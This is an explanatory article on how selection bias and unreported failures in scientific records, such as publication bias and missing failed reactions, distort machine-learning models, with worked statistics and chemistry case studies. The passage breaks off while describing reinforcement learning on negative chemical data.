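# Missing failures: how selection bias and scarce negative examples in training data affect model reliability

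## What are selection bias and negative examples in training data?

A machine-learning model is a program that takes its settings from past cases, called training data, and makes predictions about new ones. Selection bias is a systematic difference between the cases in the training data and the cases people will use the model on, caused by how cases entered the data. A negative example is a training item that shows a failure, such as a chemical reaction that gave no product or a wrong answer to an exam question. The cases missing from training data are often failures. Chemists seldom write up reactions that did not work, journal editors prefer positive findings, and engineers who train language models (programs that produce text by predicting the next word) often keep the good answers and delete the rest.

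The statistical study of selection bias is older than language models. Econometricians encountered it in surveys, since the people who choose to respond are not a random sample, and in 1979 James Heckman published a correction for it in work that later won a Nobel prize. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) formulates the problem for machine learning with three symbols. The input, x, is everything the model knows about a case. The outcome, y, is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Inclusion, s, is 1 if the case entered the data and 0 if it did not.

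People want the model to estimate p(y | x), the probability of the outcome given the input. But the model trains only on cases that somebody kept, marked s = 1, so it learns p(y | x, s=1), the probability of the outcome given the input and given that the case was kept. Adding more kept cases doesn't change this. The two probabilities can be equal, depending on what determined s.

### Cases nobody tried and failures nobody recorded

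*Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Boser, Spies and Glorius, 2026) describes two biases in the records of chemistry. Chemists favour familiar conditions, established protocols and reagents they can easily buy, so large regions of possible chemistry contain no experiments. They also tend not to report reactions that fail or yield little. The paper calls the first problem selection bias and the second reporting bias. In the wider statistical sense both are selection bias, because s depends on x in the first and on y in the second. Publication bias is reporting bias in the scientific literature. The unpublished results are usually called the file drawer, a name given by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal.

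Selection that depends only on the inputs is the milder problem. If a chemist runs ten palladium reactions for every nickel one but records every result, there are few nickel results, but their success rate still estimates the true rate for nickel. In symbols, p(y | x, s=1) = p(y | x). Zadrozny shows that a method that models p(y | x) directly, such as logistic regression, reaches the right answer as the data grow, provided every x has some chance of selection.

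This does not hold for every method. In her experiment on a standard benchmark, people under 30 were nine times as likely to enter the training set as people over 30. As the training set grew, the bias did less harm to logistic regression. But naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features of a case as independent of each other once the outcome is known, got worse with more of the biased data. The condition that every x has some chance of being selected also matters. Where nobody has ever tried an input, no amount of data from elsewhere can determine p(y | x), and the model has to extrapolate.

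Selection on outcomes is a different matter, because the filter acts on the very thing the model is supposed to predict.

### What selective reporting does to the numbers

Suppose 300 of 1,000 experiments succeed, and researchers report 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. They would then report 270 successes and 70 failures, so 79% of the 340 reports would be successes, even though the true success rate is 30%.

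The general rule is easiest to see in odds, the number of successes per failure. Write r₁ for the share of successes that researchers report and r₀ for the share of failures. Bayes' rule gives the make-up of the reported cases at any input x:

p(y=1 | x, s=1) = r₁ × p(y=1 | x) / p(s=1 | x)

p(y=0 | x, s=1) = r₀ × p(y=0 | x) / p(s=1 | x)

Divide the first line by the second and the awkward term p(s=1 | x) cancels:

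**observed odds = true odds × (r₁ / r₀)**

In the example, the true odds are 300 to 700, or 0.43, and the ratio of reporting rates is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Multiplying them gives 3.86, or odds of 270 to 70.

Suppose the thousand experiments consisted of 400 of a type that works 60% of the time and 600 of a type that works 10% of the time, which still gives 300 successes (240 plus 60). Selection multiplies the odds of success by nine for both types. The first type's odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to 13.5 to 1, so it appears to succeed about 93% of the time. The second type's odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 1, so it appears to succeed 50% of the time. A model that learned these rates would still rank the two types correctly, but it would overestimate the first type's success rate by 33 percentage points and the second's by 40.

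### Calibration, ranking and specificity

A reliable model is consistently right, has confidence that matches its accuracy, and can recognise what is false or will fail. No single number measures all of this.

A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% chance of success should succeed. A common summary is expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the actual success rate in each bin, weighted by bin size. For the two-group model above, this error is about 0.37 over all 1,000 experiments, where 0 is perfect, but exactly 0 over the 340 reported experiments. Testing the model on held-out cases from the same reports will therefore not reveal its miscalibration.

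The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Multiplying everyone's odds by nine does not change the AUC.

Specificity, which Boser and colleagues call negative recall, is the share of actual negatives that a model identifies as negative. Suppose a chemist runs only the experiments that the model gives at least a 50% chance of success. With the true probabilities, she would skip all 600 experiments of the poor type and avoid 540 of the 700 failures, a specificity of 77%. With the distorted probabilities, she would skip nothing, and specificity would be zero. She could fix this by raising her cut-off to, say, 70%, but only if she knew that the probabilities were inflated and roughly by how much.

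### When the distortion is correctable

Selecting on outcomes is sometimes good practice. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommend it to political scientists who study wars. Of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, only 1,042 were at war, and a researcher who collects every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs loses little. Logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Multiplying all the odds by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to that logarithm, so the weights on the inputs stay right and only the constant moves. The correction is to subtract

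ln [ ((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ)) ]

from the constant, where τ is the true share of positives and ȳ the share in the sample. For the thousand experiments the bracket is (0.7 / 0.3) × (270 / 70) = 9, the ratio of reporting rates again. Nobody needs to know the reporting rates themselves, then. The true success rate is enough. Students of war can get it by counting countries and wars, but someone with a stack of published papers usually cannot.

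This assumes that the reporting rates are the same for every input. If researchers still report 90% of successes, but report half the failures for the type that succeeds 60% of the time and only 2% for the type that succeeds 10% of the time, the apparent success rates are 73% and 83%, and the ranking reverses. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the odds rule with a separate factor for each group of people. One of its examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the tax administration's fraud data relied heavily on tips from citizens. If citizens reported non-Dutch fraudsters more readily than Dutch ones, the two groups had different factors, and the data would overstate the difference in risk between them. King and Zeng warn of a less obvious case, in which a study compares liver-cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample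 of healthy Americans. The patients also differ in having sought care and found the right specialist, so the design unintentionally selects on x.

Real learning methods follow the odds rule only roughly. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) randomly discarded cases of the more common class until the classes were equal, using five public datasets and two kinds of model built from decision trees. Mean calibration error rose from 0.052 to 0.186 while AUC fell only from 0.850 to 0.839, which is the pattern the odds rule predicts. On the most imbalanced dataset, with 70 negatives per positive, the error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of that increase to the small training set of about 50 cases that remained, because a comparison model trained on a random sample of the same size did equally badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the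 effect of size from that of the altered odds. A model based only on the one-to-one mix would predict 50% when the true rate is 1.4%, an error of 0.49 at any sample size.

The textbook correction does not always work on such models either. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) reports that after correction, a random forest's average prediction still varied with the sampling rate and with one of the forest's settings.

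### When no failure is reported

If r₀ is zero, the rule fails because it divides by zero. The two groups then supply 216 and 54 reports, all successes. Both types appear to work 100% of the time, and a model that always predicts "success" fits the data perfectly.

Those 216 reports could come from 400 attempts at a 60% success rate or from 2,400 attempts at 10%, so the counts cannot be used to tell a good method from a popular one, or even to rank methods by success rate. A few reported failures help much more, because the odds of success calculated from the reports are then finite and can be corrected with a known base rate. Without any reported failures, the missing information has to come from new experiments, an assumption, or a pool of cases with unknown outcomes, as in positive-unlabeled learning.

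### Three kinds of negative example

People use "negative example" for at least three things, and the evidence about one does not automatically carry over to another.

A *failed outcome* is something that did not work in the world, such as a reaction without product, a drug that did nothing, or a trial with a null result. The threshold for failure is partly a convention. Boser and colleagues, for example, count a reaction as positive if its yield exceeds 20%. The cause of a failure also matters, since a reaction that failed because of a leaking flask is poor evidence about the chemistry. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) proposes sorting failures into flawed methods, sound experiments that found nothing, and cases where one cannot tell which it was. Lee calls the scheme preliminary and untested.

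A failed outcome can also enter the record mislabeled as a success, when someone publishes a false positive. Favier and colleagues call this kind of error label bias and treat it separately from selection, because the case is in the data and only its recorded outcome is wrong. Some measures combine the two. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. Selective publication, underpowered studies and flexible analysis all widen that gap, so it is not a count of missing failures.

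Some *wrong answers* are more plausible than others. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) uses school science questions such as "Which substance is a compound?", where the right answer is table salt. "Salt water" is a near miss, a plausible answer that differs only slightly from the right one. "Is playing the piano", taken from an unrelated test, is also wrong, but hardly anyone would be tempted to choose it.

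*Unwanted behaviour* is output that people do not want from a system, whether or not it is false. Examples include abuse, dangerous instructions, and replies that a human judge rejected in favour of better ones. Such output counts as negative because it fails a standard that somebody chose.

The same document can be a negative example in one sense and a positive example in another. An accurate, well-written paper about a drug that failed describes a failure, but for a language model it is also a positive example of how to write about drugs.

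### The stages of language-model training

*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of documents, with no separate outcome y to learn. It approximates the distribution of text given that somebody wrote it, somebody published it, and a quality filter (a rule or classifier that decides which documents enter the corpus) let it through. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) notes that if the text mostly concerns firms that survived, the associations in the model approximate p(x | S=1), where S stands for survival.

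That text still contains many failures, including false claims, buggy code and abuse. Most of them are not labeled as failures. Training makes a wrong sentence more probable, just as it does any other sentence.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, engineers train the pretrained model further to reproduce chosen example answers. This training is usually positive-only. The examples often come from rejection sampling, in which the model generates many answers to each question and training continues on those that pass a check. Because the training data contains no answers marked as wrong, the model has to learn what is false from correct examples alone.

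Language models are trained on rejected answers during *preference training*, in which human judges compare two replies to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers fit a second model to imitate these judgements and use its scores to train the first. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains on the pairs of better and worse replies. Hamdan and Yuret write that language models are trained on negative examples only in this last phase. That is a fair description of the usual process if a negative example must be labelled as one, but engineers can also put labelled mistakes into the earlier stages.

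*Reinforcement learning* does not need human judges when a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training raises the probability of those that pass and, in many versions, lowers the probability of those that fail. The model produces these failures itself during training, so people's tendency to leave failures unpublished does not affect which ones it learns from.

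## How many failures are missing from the scientific record?

Journals don't record unpublished failures, so researchers estimate their number indirectly. Some measure how often published papers report success and judge whether that rate is plausible. Others take a list of studies compiled before anyone knew the results and check which were published. The second method gives much stronger evidence, but only a few areas of science keep such lists.

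### How often papers report success

The best-known count comes from *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (Fanelli, 2012), which covers more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007 whose authors said they had "tested" a hypothesis. The share of papers reporting support for their hypothesis grew by over 22% in relative terms, from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007 according to *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* (de Winter and Dodou, 2015).

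They also point out weaknesses in the count. Fanelli coded the papers himself, knowing which discipline each came from, and he coded those from 2000 to 2007 before those from the 1990s. If his standards changed as he worked, the change would look like a historical trend. The disciplines also differ little, averaging 78% positive results in the physical sciences, 80% in the biological sciences and 82% in the social sciences. "Disappearing" refers to the share of negative results, and Fanelli later clarified that their absolute number had not declined.

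De Winter and Dodou tried to settle the trend by searching abstracts automatically, mostly for p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and most fields call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The share of abstracts with a p-value just under that threshold (0.041 to 0.049) was about ten times as high in 2013 as in 1990, while the share with one just above it (0.051 to 0.059) was less than four times as high. This suggests a growing preference for success. But the expression "p > 0.05" became 4.8 times as common over the same period and "p < 0.05" only 1.4 times as common, which suggests the opposite.

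*Biomedical Studies Published With Negative Results Over the Past Decade* (Varkey, Thomas and Gourna Paleoudis, 2025) examined the first 300 eligible papers of each year from 2014 to 2024 and found between 2 and 6 a year with solely negative results. That is about 1% to 2%, compared with 14% in the last year of Fanelli's data, but this measure is narrower because it excludes papers that report both null and positive findings. The annual number fell from 6 to 3, but these counts are far too small to establish a decline.

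### What a high success rate can prove

Scientists may mostly test hypotheses they already have good reason to believe. If so, most tests should succeed, and a high success rate is not evidence that failures are being suppressed. This would be selection on inputs, which harms a model trained on the results less than selection on outcomes does.

Some arithmetic shows how far the innocent explanation can stretch. Let π be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let power be the chance that a study detects an effect that is really there. If researchers report every result and accept a 5% risk of a false positive, then

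share of positive results = π × power + (1 − π) × 0.05

A common target for statistical power is 80%. At that level, a field that tested only true hypotheses would get positive results 80% of the time, so it would not reach 86%. At 95% power, 86% is possible if nine in ten hypotheses are true. The argument therefore depends on the studies' power, which a count of positive papers does not measure.

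Statisticians apply similar reasoning to small sets of experiments. If ten independent experiments each have 80% power to detect a real effect, the chance that all ten succeed is about 11%. *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* uses a formal version of this reasoning, the Test for Excess Significance, which estimates how likely the observed number of successes would be with proper sampling, appropriate analysis and full reporting. A very low probability is grounds for suspicion, but readers can't determine from it whether the researchers hid a failed experiment or dropped participants until the experiment worked.

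### Following studies from the start

Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS) is a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs researchers' survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. A typical experiment randomly assigns people to different wordings of the same question. Reviewers vet every proposal, samples must be large enough for adequate statistical power, and the programme keeps a public archive of every experiment it has run.

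Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, tracked the 249 studies that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012. They searched for papers and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none. For 221 studies, they determined both the result and what happened to the study. They called a result strong if the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses, and null if all or most of the hypotheses lacked support.

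| Result | Never written up | Written, not published | Published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 31 | 7 | 10 | 48 |
| Mixed | 10 | 32 | 40 | 82 |
| Strong | 4 | 31 | 56 | 91 |

Researchers published 62% of the strong results and 21% of the null ones, so strong results were about three times as likely to be published. There were 1.9 strong results for every null result among the studies conducted, and 5.6 for every null result among those published. Even with complete reporting, null results would have made up only 22% of the total, so a mostly positive literature does not by itself show that results are missing.

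Franco and colleagues relied on researchers' own descriptions of their results because they could not always tell which analysis the researchers had intended. They report that their findings hold even with unrealistic amounts of misclassification. TESS studies are also unusual in that researchers had to win a competitive grant to run them. Franco and colleagues argue that this gives the researchers more reason than most to publish whatever they find, so the bias is unlikely to be milder elsewhere. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

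*Reporting all results efficiently* cites an assessment that 50 to 80% of projects funded by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health never lead to a publication. That figure alone doesn't show whether the record is biased, because bias depends on the ratio between the reporting rates for successes and failures.

Drug trials provide a second list, because companies must register with the FDA the trials they intend to use in support of a new drug, and must submit the results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's judgments of 74 trials with what appeared in journals. Of the 38 trials the FDA judged positive, 37 were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were not published, 3 were published as failures, and 11 were published in a form that conveyed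 a positive outcome. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA judged 38 of all 74 (51%) positive.

If every published trial had been reported in line with the FDA's verdict, the journals would have contained 37 successes and 14 other trials, a success rate of 73%. Non-publication therefore raised the success rate from 51% to 73%, and favourable write-ups raised it further to 94%. Positive trials were published at 2.5 times the rate of other trials, not far from the ratio of 3 for survey experiments.

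### Psychology with and without a guarantee of publication

Psychology has no such list, but its Registered Report format removes much of the incentive to hide failures. Reviewers judge the question and the method before the researchers run the study, and the journal commits to publishing the outcome whatever it is. *An excess of positive results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared Registered Reports with standard psychology papers. According to Lee, who cites the comparison as a controlled test of publication bias, 96% of 152 standard papers had positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports.

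Suppression alone probably can't explain the gap between 44% and 96%. To turn a true rate of 44% into an apparent 96%, psychologists would have to publish successes about 30 times as readily as failures. The measured ratio for survey experiments, many of them by psychologists, was about 3. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from flexible analysis, which turns null results into positive ones and is much harder under a fixed plan. Some may also come from the choice of question, because studies weren't randomly assigned to the two formats. Researchers who doubt a hypothesis or want to check someone else's finding have the most to gain from guaranteed publication. So 44% is not an estimate of how often psychologists' ideas are right in general. The comparison is still better evidence than a positive rate alone, because its benchmark comes from the same field and a format in which failures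 could be published.

### Failures that appear as successes

Favourable write-ups also occur in machine learning. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as the speed and pressure of a fluid change across space and time. Standard solvers usually compute an approximate answer on a grid, and a finer grid makes the answer more accurate but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce the answer faster. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 articles that compare the speed of such a network with that of a standard solver on equations related to fluids. The articles reported that the network was faster in 76 cases and slower in 4.

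They then asked whether the comparisons were fair. A network and a solver should be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the solver should be efficient for the problem. Of the 76 articles claiming that a network outperformed a solver, 60 failed to meet at least one of these conditions. Researchers can easily break the first condition by accident when they generate training data with a slow, very accurate solver, train a less accurate network on it, and then report how much faster the network is. The solver could also have been much faster at lower accuracy.

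One of the most cited articles in the review, on a network called the Fourier neural operator, reports 0.005 seconds for the network and 2.2 seconds for a solver on a grid of 256 by 256 points. Its headline claim is a speed-up of up to a thousand times. When McGreivy and Hakim tried a different solver on a much coarser grid, the network was only seven times faster. Another network, for a simple model of fluid flow called Burgers' equation, went from being up to a thousand times faster than a solver to being ten times slower.

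McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten articles this way, and the stronger solver beat the network in seven. Those ten were mostly highly cited articles on relatively simple problems, so the 70% failure rate can't be assumed to hold for the whole group. Deciding whether a comparison was fair also involves judgement. McGreivy and Hakim emailed the researchers behind every article and received 15 replies, six of which disagreed. They revised six entries in their main table as a result of the replies.

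Weak baselines cause failures to be recorded as successes. Training a model on articles that use them would teach it that worse methods are better, and adding every unpublished failure in the field would not correct those labels.

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs of missing results. Among the 400 articles that cite one prominent success in the field, they found 232 whose abstracts state whether results were good or bad. Of these, 220 mention only positive results, 12 mention both kinds, and none mentions only negative ones. Authors use abstracts to promote their work, so some failures may appear only in the main text.

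For a sharper test, they collected 60 articles that use a physics-informed neural network and check its accuracy against a standard solver. Specialists know that these networks are slower than standard solvers at this kind of problem. The researchers who ran these comparisons must have noticed that the network took hours or days while the solver took seconds or minutes, yet only 7 of the 60 articles report the relative speed anywhere, and only 5 do so in the abstract. Of the 76 articles that claim a win, 61 put the speed comparison in the abstract.

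This contrast, 80% against 8%, which McGreivy and Hakim present as a natural experiment, isn't quite fair, because the 76 articles had to compare speeds to be included and the 60 did not. Among the articles that did compare speeds, 61 of 76 in one group and 5 of 7 in the other put the comparison in the abstract, which is hardly a difference. It is still hard to explain why only 7 of the 60 compared speeds without assuming some reluctance to report bad news, but nobody has counted how many comparable articles about other networks leave out speed. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of underreporting, not proof.

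### Where failures drop out

In the survey experiments, most of the missing null results were lost before journals could reject them, although rejection is a popular explanation for the file drawer. Researchers never wrote up 65% of their null results, compared with 4% of their strong ones. Once a paper was written, the result made little difference to its chance of publication. Of the written-up studies, 10 of 17 with null results were published (59%), as were 56 of 87 with strong results (64%). Franco and colleagues note that studies of medical research have also found little or no editorial bias against null findings.

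Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed explanations from researchers who had abandoned null results. Fifteen believed the results had no chance of publication, though some found them interesting. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two had failed to find support for their hypotheses in their TESS studies, but eventually published papers supporting those hypotheses using smaller and less representative samples.

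A follow-up, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025), examines TESS projects that began after the ones Franco and colleagues studied. Researchers were still less likely to write up insignificant results, but this tendency was substantially weaker than in the previous decade. In *Knowledge Production Processes*, an earlier working paper on applicants to the same programme, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023) found that statistical significance did not affect the chance of publication once a researcher had submitted a manuscript.

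Editors and reviewers may not be neutral toward null results. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues gave economists descriptions of studies that differed only in whether the result was null. The economists rated the null versions as less publishable, less important and lower in quality. They also thought the estimates were less precise, although the precision was identical. The penalty was about as large among journal editors as among PhD students.

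Both findings can be true. Researchers write up only some of their null results, presumably the most interesting or conclusive ones, and those may do as well as an average positive paper even if reviewers mark them down for being null. Authors who expect a penalty also don't submit, so the penalty can keep null results out of the literature without causing many rejections. And 17 written-up null studies are too few to rule out a moderate editorial bias.

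*The positivity trap* (Winthrop, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a survey of over 11,000 researchers by Springer Nature, the publisher where Winthrop works. Some 53% said they had produced null results. Of those, 68% had shared them in some form, often informally, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal. Among people who had submitted a paper based mostly or entirely on null results, 58% said it was accepted and 37% said rejected. Yet 82% of all respondents thought null results made acceptance less likely.

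That 58% is hard to interpret without an acceptance rate for the same people's positive papers. The 53% is oddly low. If about a fifth of studies come out null, as in the TESS archive, most people who have run five studies should have seen at least one null result. Respondents may have forgotten their null results, or never thought of them as results. Publishers also have a commercial interest in more submissions, but the pattern of few submissions and fewer outright rejections matches the independent evidence.

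### Registered Reports and places to publish null results

Registered Reports have the best evidence behind them. More than half of those in the psychology comparison reported no support for the hypothesis. Most failures are lost at the writing stage, and guaranteed publication gives researchers a reason to finish the paper. But the comparison included only 71 Registered Reports, a tiny number next to psychology's ordinary output. McGreivy and Hakim want machine-learning journals and conferences to adopt the format. They also suggest that funders set shared challenge problems with agreed scoring, which would leave researchers less room to choose a weak method to compare against.

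There is less evidence so far that journals and repositories for null results help. Library Learning Space (2024), summarising a feature in *Nature*, reports a 2022 survey of French researchers in chemistry, physics, engineering and environmental science, in which 81% had produced relevant negative results and 75% were willing to publish them, but only 12.5% had had the opportunity. Outlets exist, but in the Springer Nature survey only 15% of researchers knew of a journal that encourages null results. The biomedical counts up to 2024 show no sign of an increase.

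The TESS archive, by contrast, includes each study from the time it runs, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether a failure is worth depositing. This allowed Franco and colleagues to count the missing papers. The file drawer shrank among later TESS studies, which coincided with the wider movement for open science. The follow-up interprets the decline as a sign that researchers now value null results more, but no one has isolated which change was responsible. The archive also preserves data without requiring anyone to interpret them, so a reader who wants the findings of the 31 null studies that nobody wrote up has to run the analyses.

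## What happens when chemistry models learn mainly from successful reactions?

Chemistry has the best measurements of how missing failures affect a model. A robot can run every combination in a grid of ingredients and record every result, including the failures. Researchers can then delete the failures, train one model on the remaining results and another on the full set, and compare their errors.

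### Yields in the literature and on screening plates

The yield of a reaction is the amount of product a chemist gets, as a percentage of the most that the starting materials could give. If the starting materials could give 10 grams and the chemist gets 6, the yield is 60%. Drug makers routinely run several reactions in sequence, so the losses compound. Five steps at 80% each leave only 33% of the possible product.

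In *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction*, Voinarovska, Kabeshov and colleagues (2023) distinguish the crude yield, of the unpurified mixture, from the isolated yield, which is often lower because purification loses some of the product.

Models learn yields from two main sources. One is literature databases, which collect reactions from patents and journals. A widely used one holds about 1.7 million reactions from US patents published between 1976 and 2016. These databases cover a huge range of chemistry thinly, and the patents often omit reagents or conditions.

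High-throughput experimentation uses automation to run many tiny reactions side by side. The standard benchmark is for the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, which drug chemists commonly use to attach nitrogen to a ring of carbon atoms. The experimenters combined 15 ring compounds, 23 additives, four palladium catalysts and three bases on three plates with 1,536 wells each, and measured every yield with the same equipment. But the dataset covers only one type of reaction and a few dozen ingredients.

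Yields in the literature look very different from yields on screening plates. A literature record usually describes conditions that a chemist has already optimised and leaves out the earlier failed attempts, while a screening plate includes every result. On one plate described in *Global reactivity models are impactful in industrial synthesis applications* (2023), about 80% of the reactions yielded less than 5%. That plate is an extreme case, since the chemists were struggling with a difficult reaction.

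Chawla, González-Montiel and colleagues (2026), in *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, write that most published yields fall between 0 and 70%. That range covers most of the scale and includes successes such as a 50% yield, so it doesn't show whether the literature contains many poor results or how many yields are close to zero.

Boser and colleagues draw the line between success and failure at a 20% yield, while other studies draw it at 10%, 5% or 1%. A reaction with an 8% yield would count as a failure under the 20% and 10% cutoffs but a success under the other two.

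### Deleting failures on purpose

In *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity*, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2022) altered datasets for four common organic reactions by adding experimental error, narrowing the range of experiments, or removing negative results. According to the journal's press release, *How clearer reporting of negative experimental results would improve reaction planning* (2022), removing negative results did the most harm and adding experimental error did the least.

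Chemistry World's *Yield-predicting AI needs chemists to stop ignoring failed experiments* reports that removing many of the low-yielding reactions from a high-throughput dataset increased a model's prediction error by more than 50%. Restricting the data to particular combinations of reagents increased it by 30%. The article's wording is ambiguous, but adding random errors to the yields seems to have increased it by less than 10%.

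It makes sense that random error does less damage than leaving out low yields. Suppose five similar reactions yield 0, 0, 10, 60 and 80%, an average of 30%. An error of a few points in each measurement would barely change that average, because the errors would tend to cancel out. Leaving out the three yields under 20% would raise the average to 70%.

The 50% and 30% figures are weaker evidence about which bias matters more in the real literature. Each depends on how strongly the team biased the data, and nobody knows how many low-yielding reactions chemists leave out of their papers. Voinarovska and colleagues summarise the study more cautiously, identifying the combination of sparse data and missing negatives as the main obstacle. On a densely sampled plate, a model can often predict a deleted failure from similar reactions, but a sparsely covered region of the literature may not contain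 any.

The team also invented failures by choosing reagent combinations at random, assigning each a yield of 0% and adding them to the training data. The model's predictions improved, presumably because most of these combinations would have failed if tested, though some may well have worked. Strieth-Kalthoff told Chemistry World that he saw the technique as a sign of how important negative data are, not as the solution.

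Connor Coley, who works on computer-assisted chemistry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the magazine that missing failures are not necessarily the main limitation of the literature. Published records often omit details that can decide whether a reaction works, such as the order in which the chemist added the reagents or whether the flask had been dried in an oven.

Recorded yields are also inconsistent, and adding every unpublished failure to the data would not remove this noise. Voinarovska and colleagues found that yields for reactions appearing more than once in the same database had a standard deviation of around 16 percentage points. They conclude that a general model's typical error on such data cannot be lower than that. The figure is only a rough guide, because they first removed pairs that agreed to within one point, which raises it, and pairs that included a zero,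 which lowers it.

### Learning what chemists like to use

Strieth-Kalthoff and his colleagues also trained models on published Buchwald–Hartwig reactions and on published Suzuki couplings, which join two carbon fragments. The models were so inaccurate that, he said, guessing the average yield would have worked about as well.

In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Beker and colleagues (2022) trained models on more than 10,000 published Suzuki couplings to predict the best solvent and base for each reaction. They tried both simple and advanced neural networks, with many ways of describing the molecules, but no model did significantly better than a rule that picks the solvent and base chemists use most often.

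They suggest several explanations, including chemists' personal preferences, the availability of certain reagents and the lack of negative data. Their experiment can't separate these. But the lack of negative data would be enough to cause much of the trouble, because there is no way to tell from successful reactions alone whether a solvent appears often because it works better or because chemists use it more.

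In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ingredients chemists use most often are also the ones that work best. They studied crystals that chemists grow from metal oxides and amines, a family of nitrogen compounds, and found that 17% of the amines appeared in 79% of the reported crystals. The team then ran 548 randomly generated experiments and found that an ingredient's popularity was unrelated to whether the reaction worked. Models trained on this random dataset outperformed models trained on a larger one that chemists had selected.

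This is selection on inputs, which a suitable model can in theory overcome with enough data. In practice, chemists use unusual ingredients so rarely that there may never be enough examples of them. The result also suggests that persuading chemists to publish their failures may not fix the data. If they keep running the same experiments, they will mostly add failures where models already have the most data.

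### Failures from laboratory notebooks

Researchers at Haverford College in Pennsylvania use the term "dark reactions" for reactions that are recorded in lab notebooks but never published. In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) used them to help train a model. The training data covered nearly 4,000 reactions from a decade of one laboratory's work, many of them failures, according to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*. The model predicted which recipes would produce compounds with both inorganic and organic parts.

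The team then tested the model's recommendations on amines that were new to the laboratory. ChemistryViews reports that 89% of the recommended reactions succeeded, compared with 78% for experienced chemists. The model's success rate did not depend on how similar the new amines were to the old ones, which suggests it had learned more than a list of familiar molecules.

The failure rate was 22% for people and 11% for the model, which is an impressive reduction. The notebooks made this model possible, because a model that sorts reactions into successes and failures needs examples of both. But the 11-point gap doesn't measure how much the failures contributed, because it compares the model with people rather than with a model that hasn't seen failures.

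Models can also perform very poorly on notebook data. Voinarovska and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted yields with an R² of 0.957 on high-throughput data. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. On 750 reactions from electronic notebooks at the drug company AstraZeneca, the same kind of network scored 0.049. Notebooks should suffer much less from reporting bias than journals do, so missing failures can't be the main reason for the low score. The notebook reactions were few and chemically diverse, so the network had few similar reactions to learn from.

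The high score on screening data is also less impressive than it looks. When researchers randomly hold back some wells of a plate for testing, the training data usually include every ingredient in those wells in other combinations. One team replaced the chemical descriptions of the ingredients with random numbers and still got an R² of 0.91, against 0.92 with descriptions based on quantum chemistry. Because the random numbers only identify the ingredients, a model can use them to predict new combinations of known ingredients, but not what a new ingredient will do.

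Large companies have more lab notebooks to draw on. *Global reactivity models are impactful in industrial synthesis applications* presents a model that chemists used to recommend reagents and detect likely failures, defined as yields of 5% or less. Tested on reactions newer than its training data, it correctly flagged 52.8% of the failures (its specificity), according to Voinarovska and colleagues. That would save a company many wasted experiments, provided the model doesn't also reject too many reactions that would have worked.

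### Training on 22 successes and 748 failures

Some models predict what a reaction will produce rather than how much. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text, so a language model can take the ingredients as input and generate the product. Most such models learn from patents, which describe reactions that worked. Griffiths, Schwaller and Lee (2021), in *Dataset Bias in the Natural Sciences*, point out that a model trained without examples of chemicals failing to react will be biased towards predicting a reaction.

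Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, looked for a way to train these models on failures. Ordinary fine-tuning is no use for this, because nobody wants the model to reproduce a wrong product. They used reinforcement learning instead:

1. They started with a model trained on 396,145 patent reactions. Its first answer was correct for about 59% of other patent reactions.

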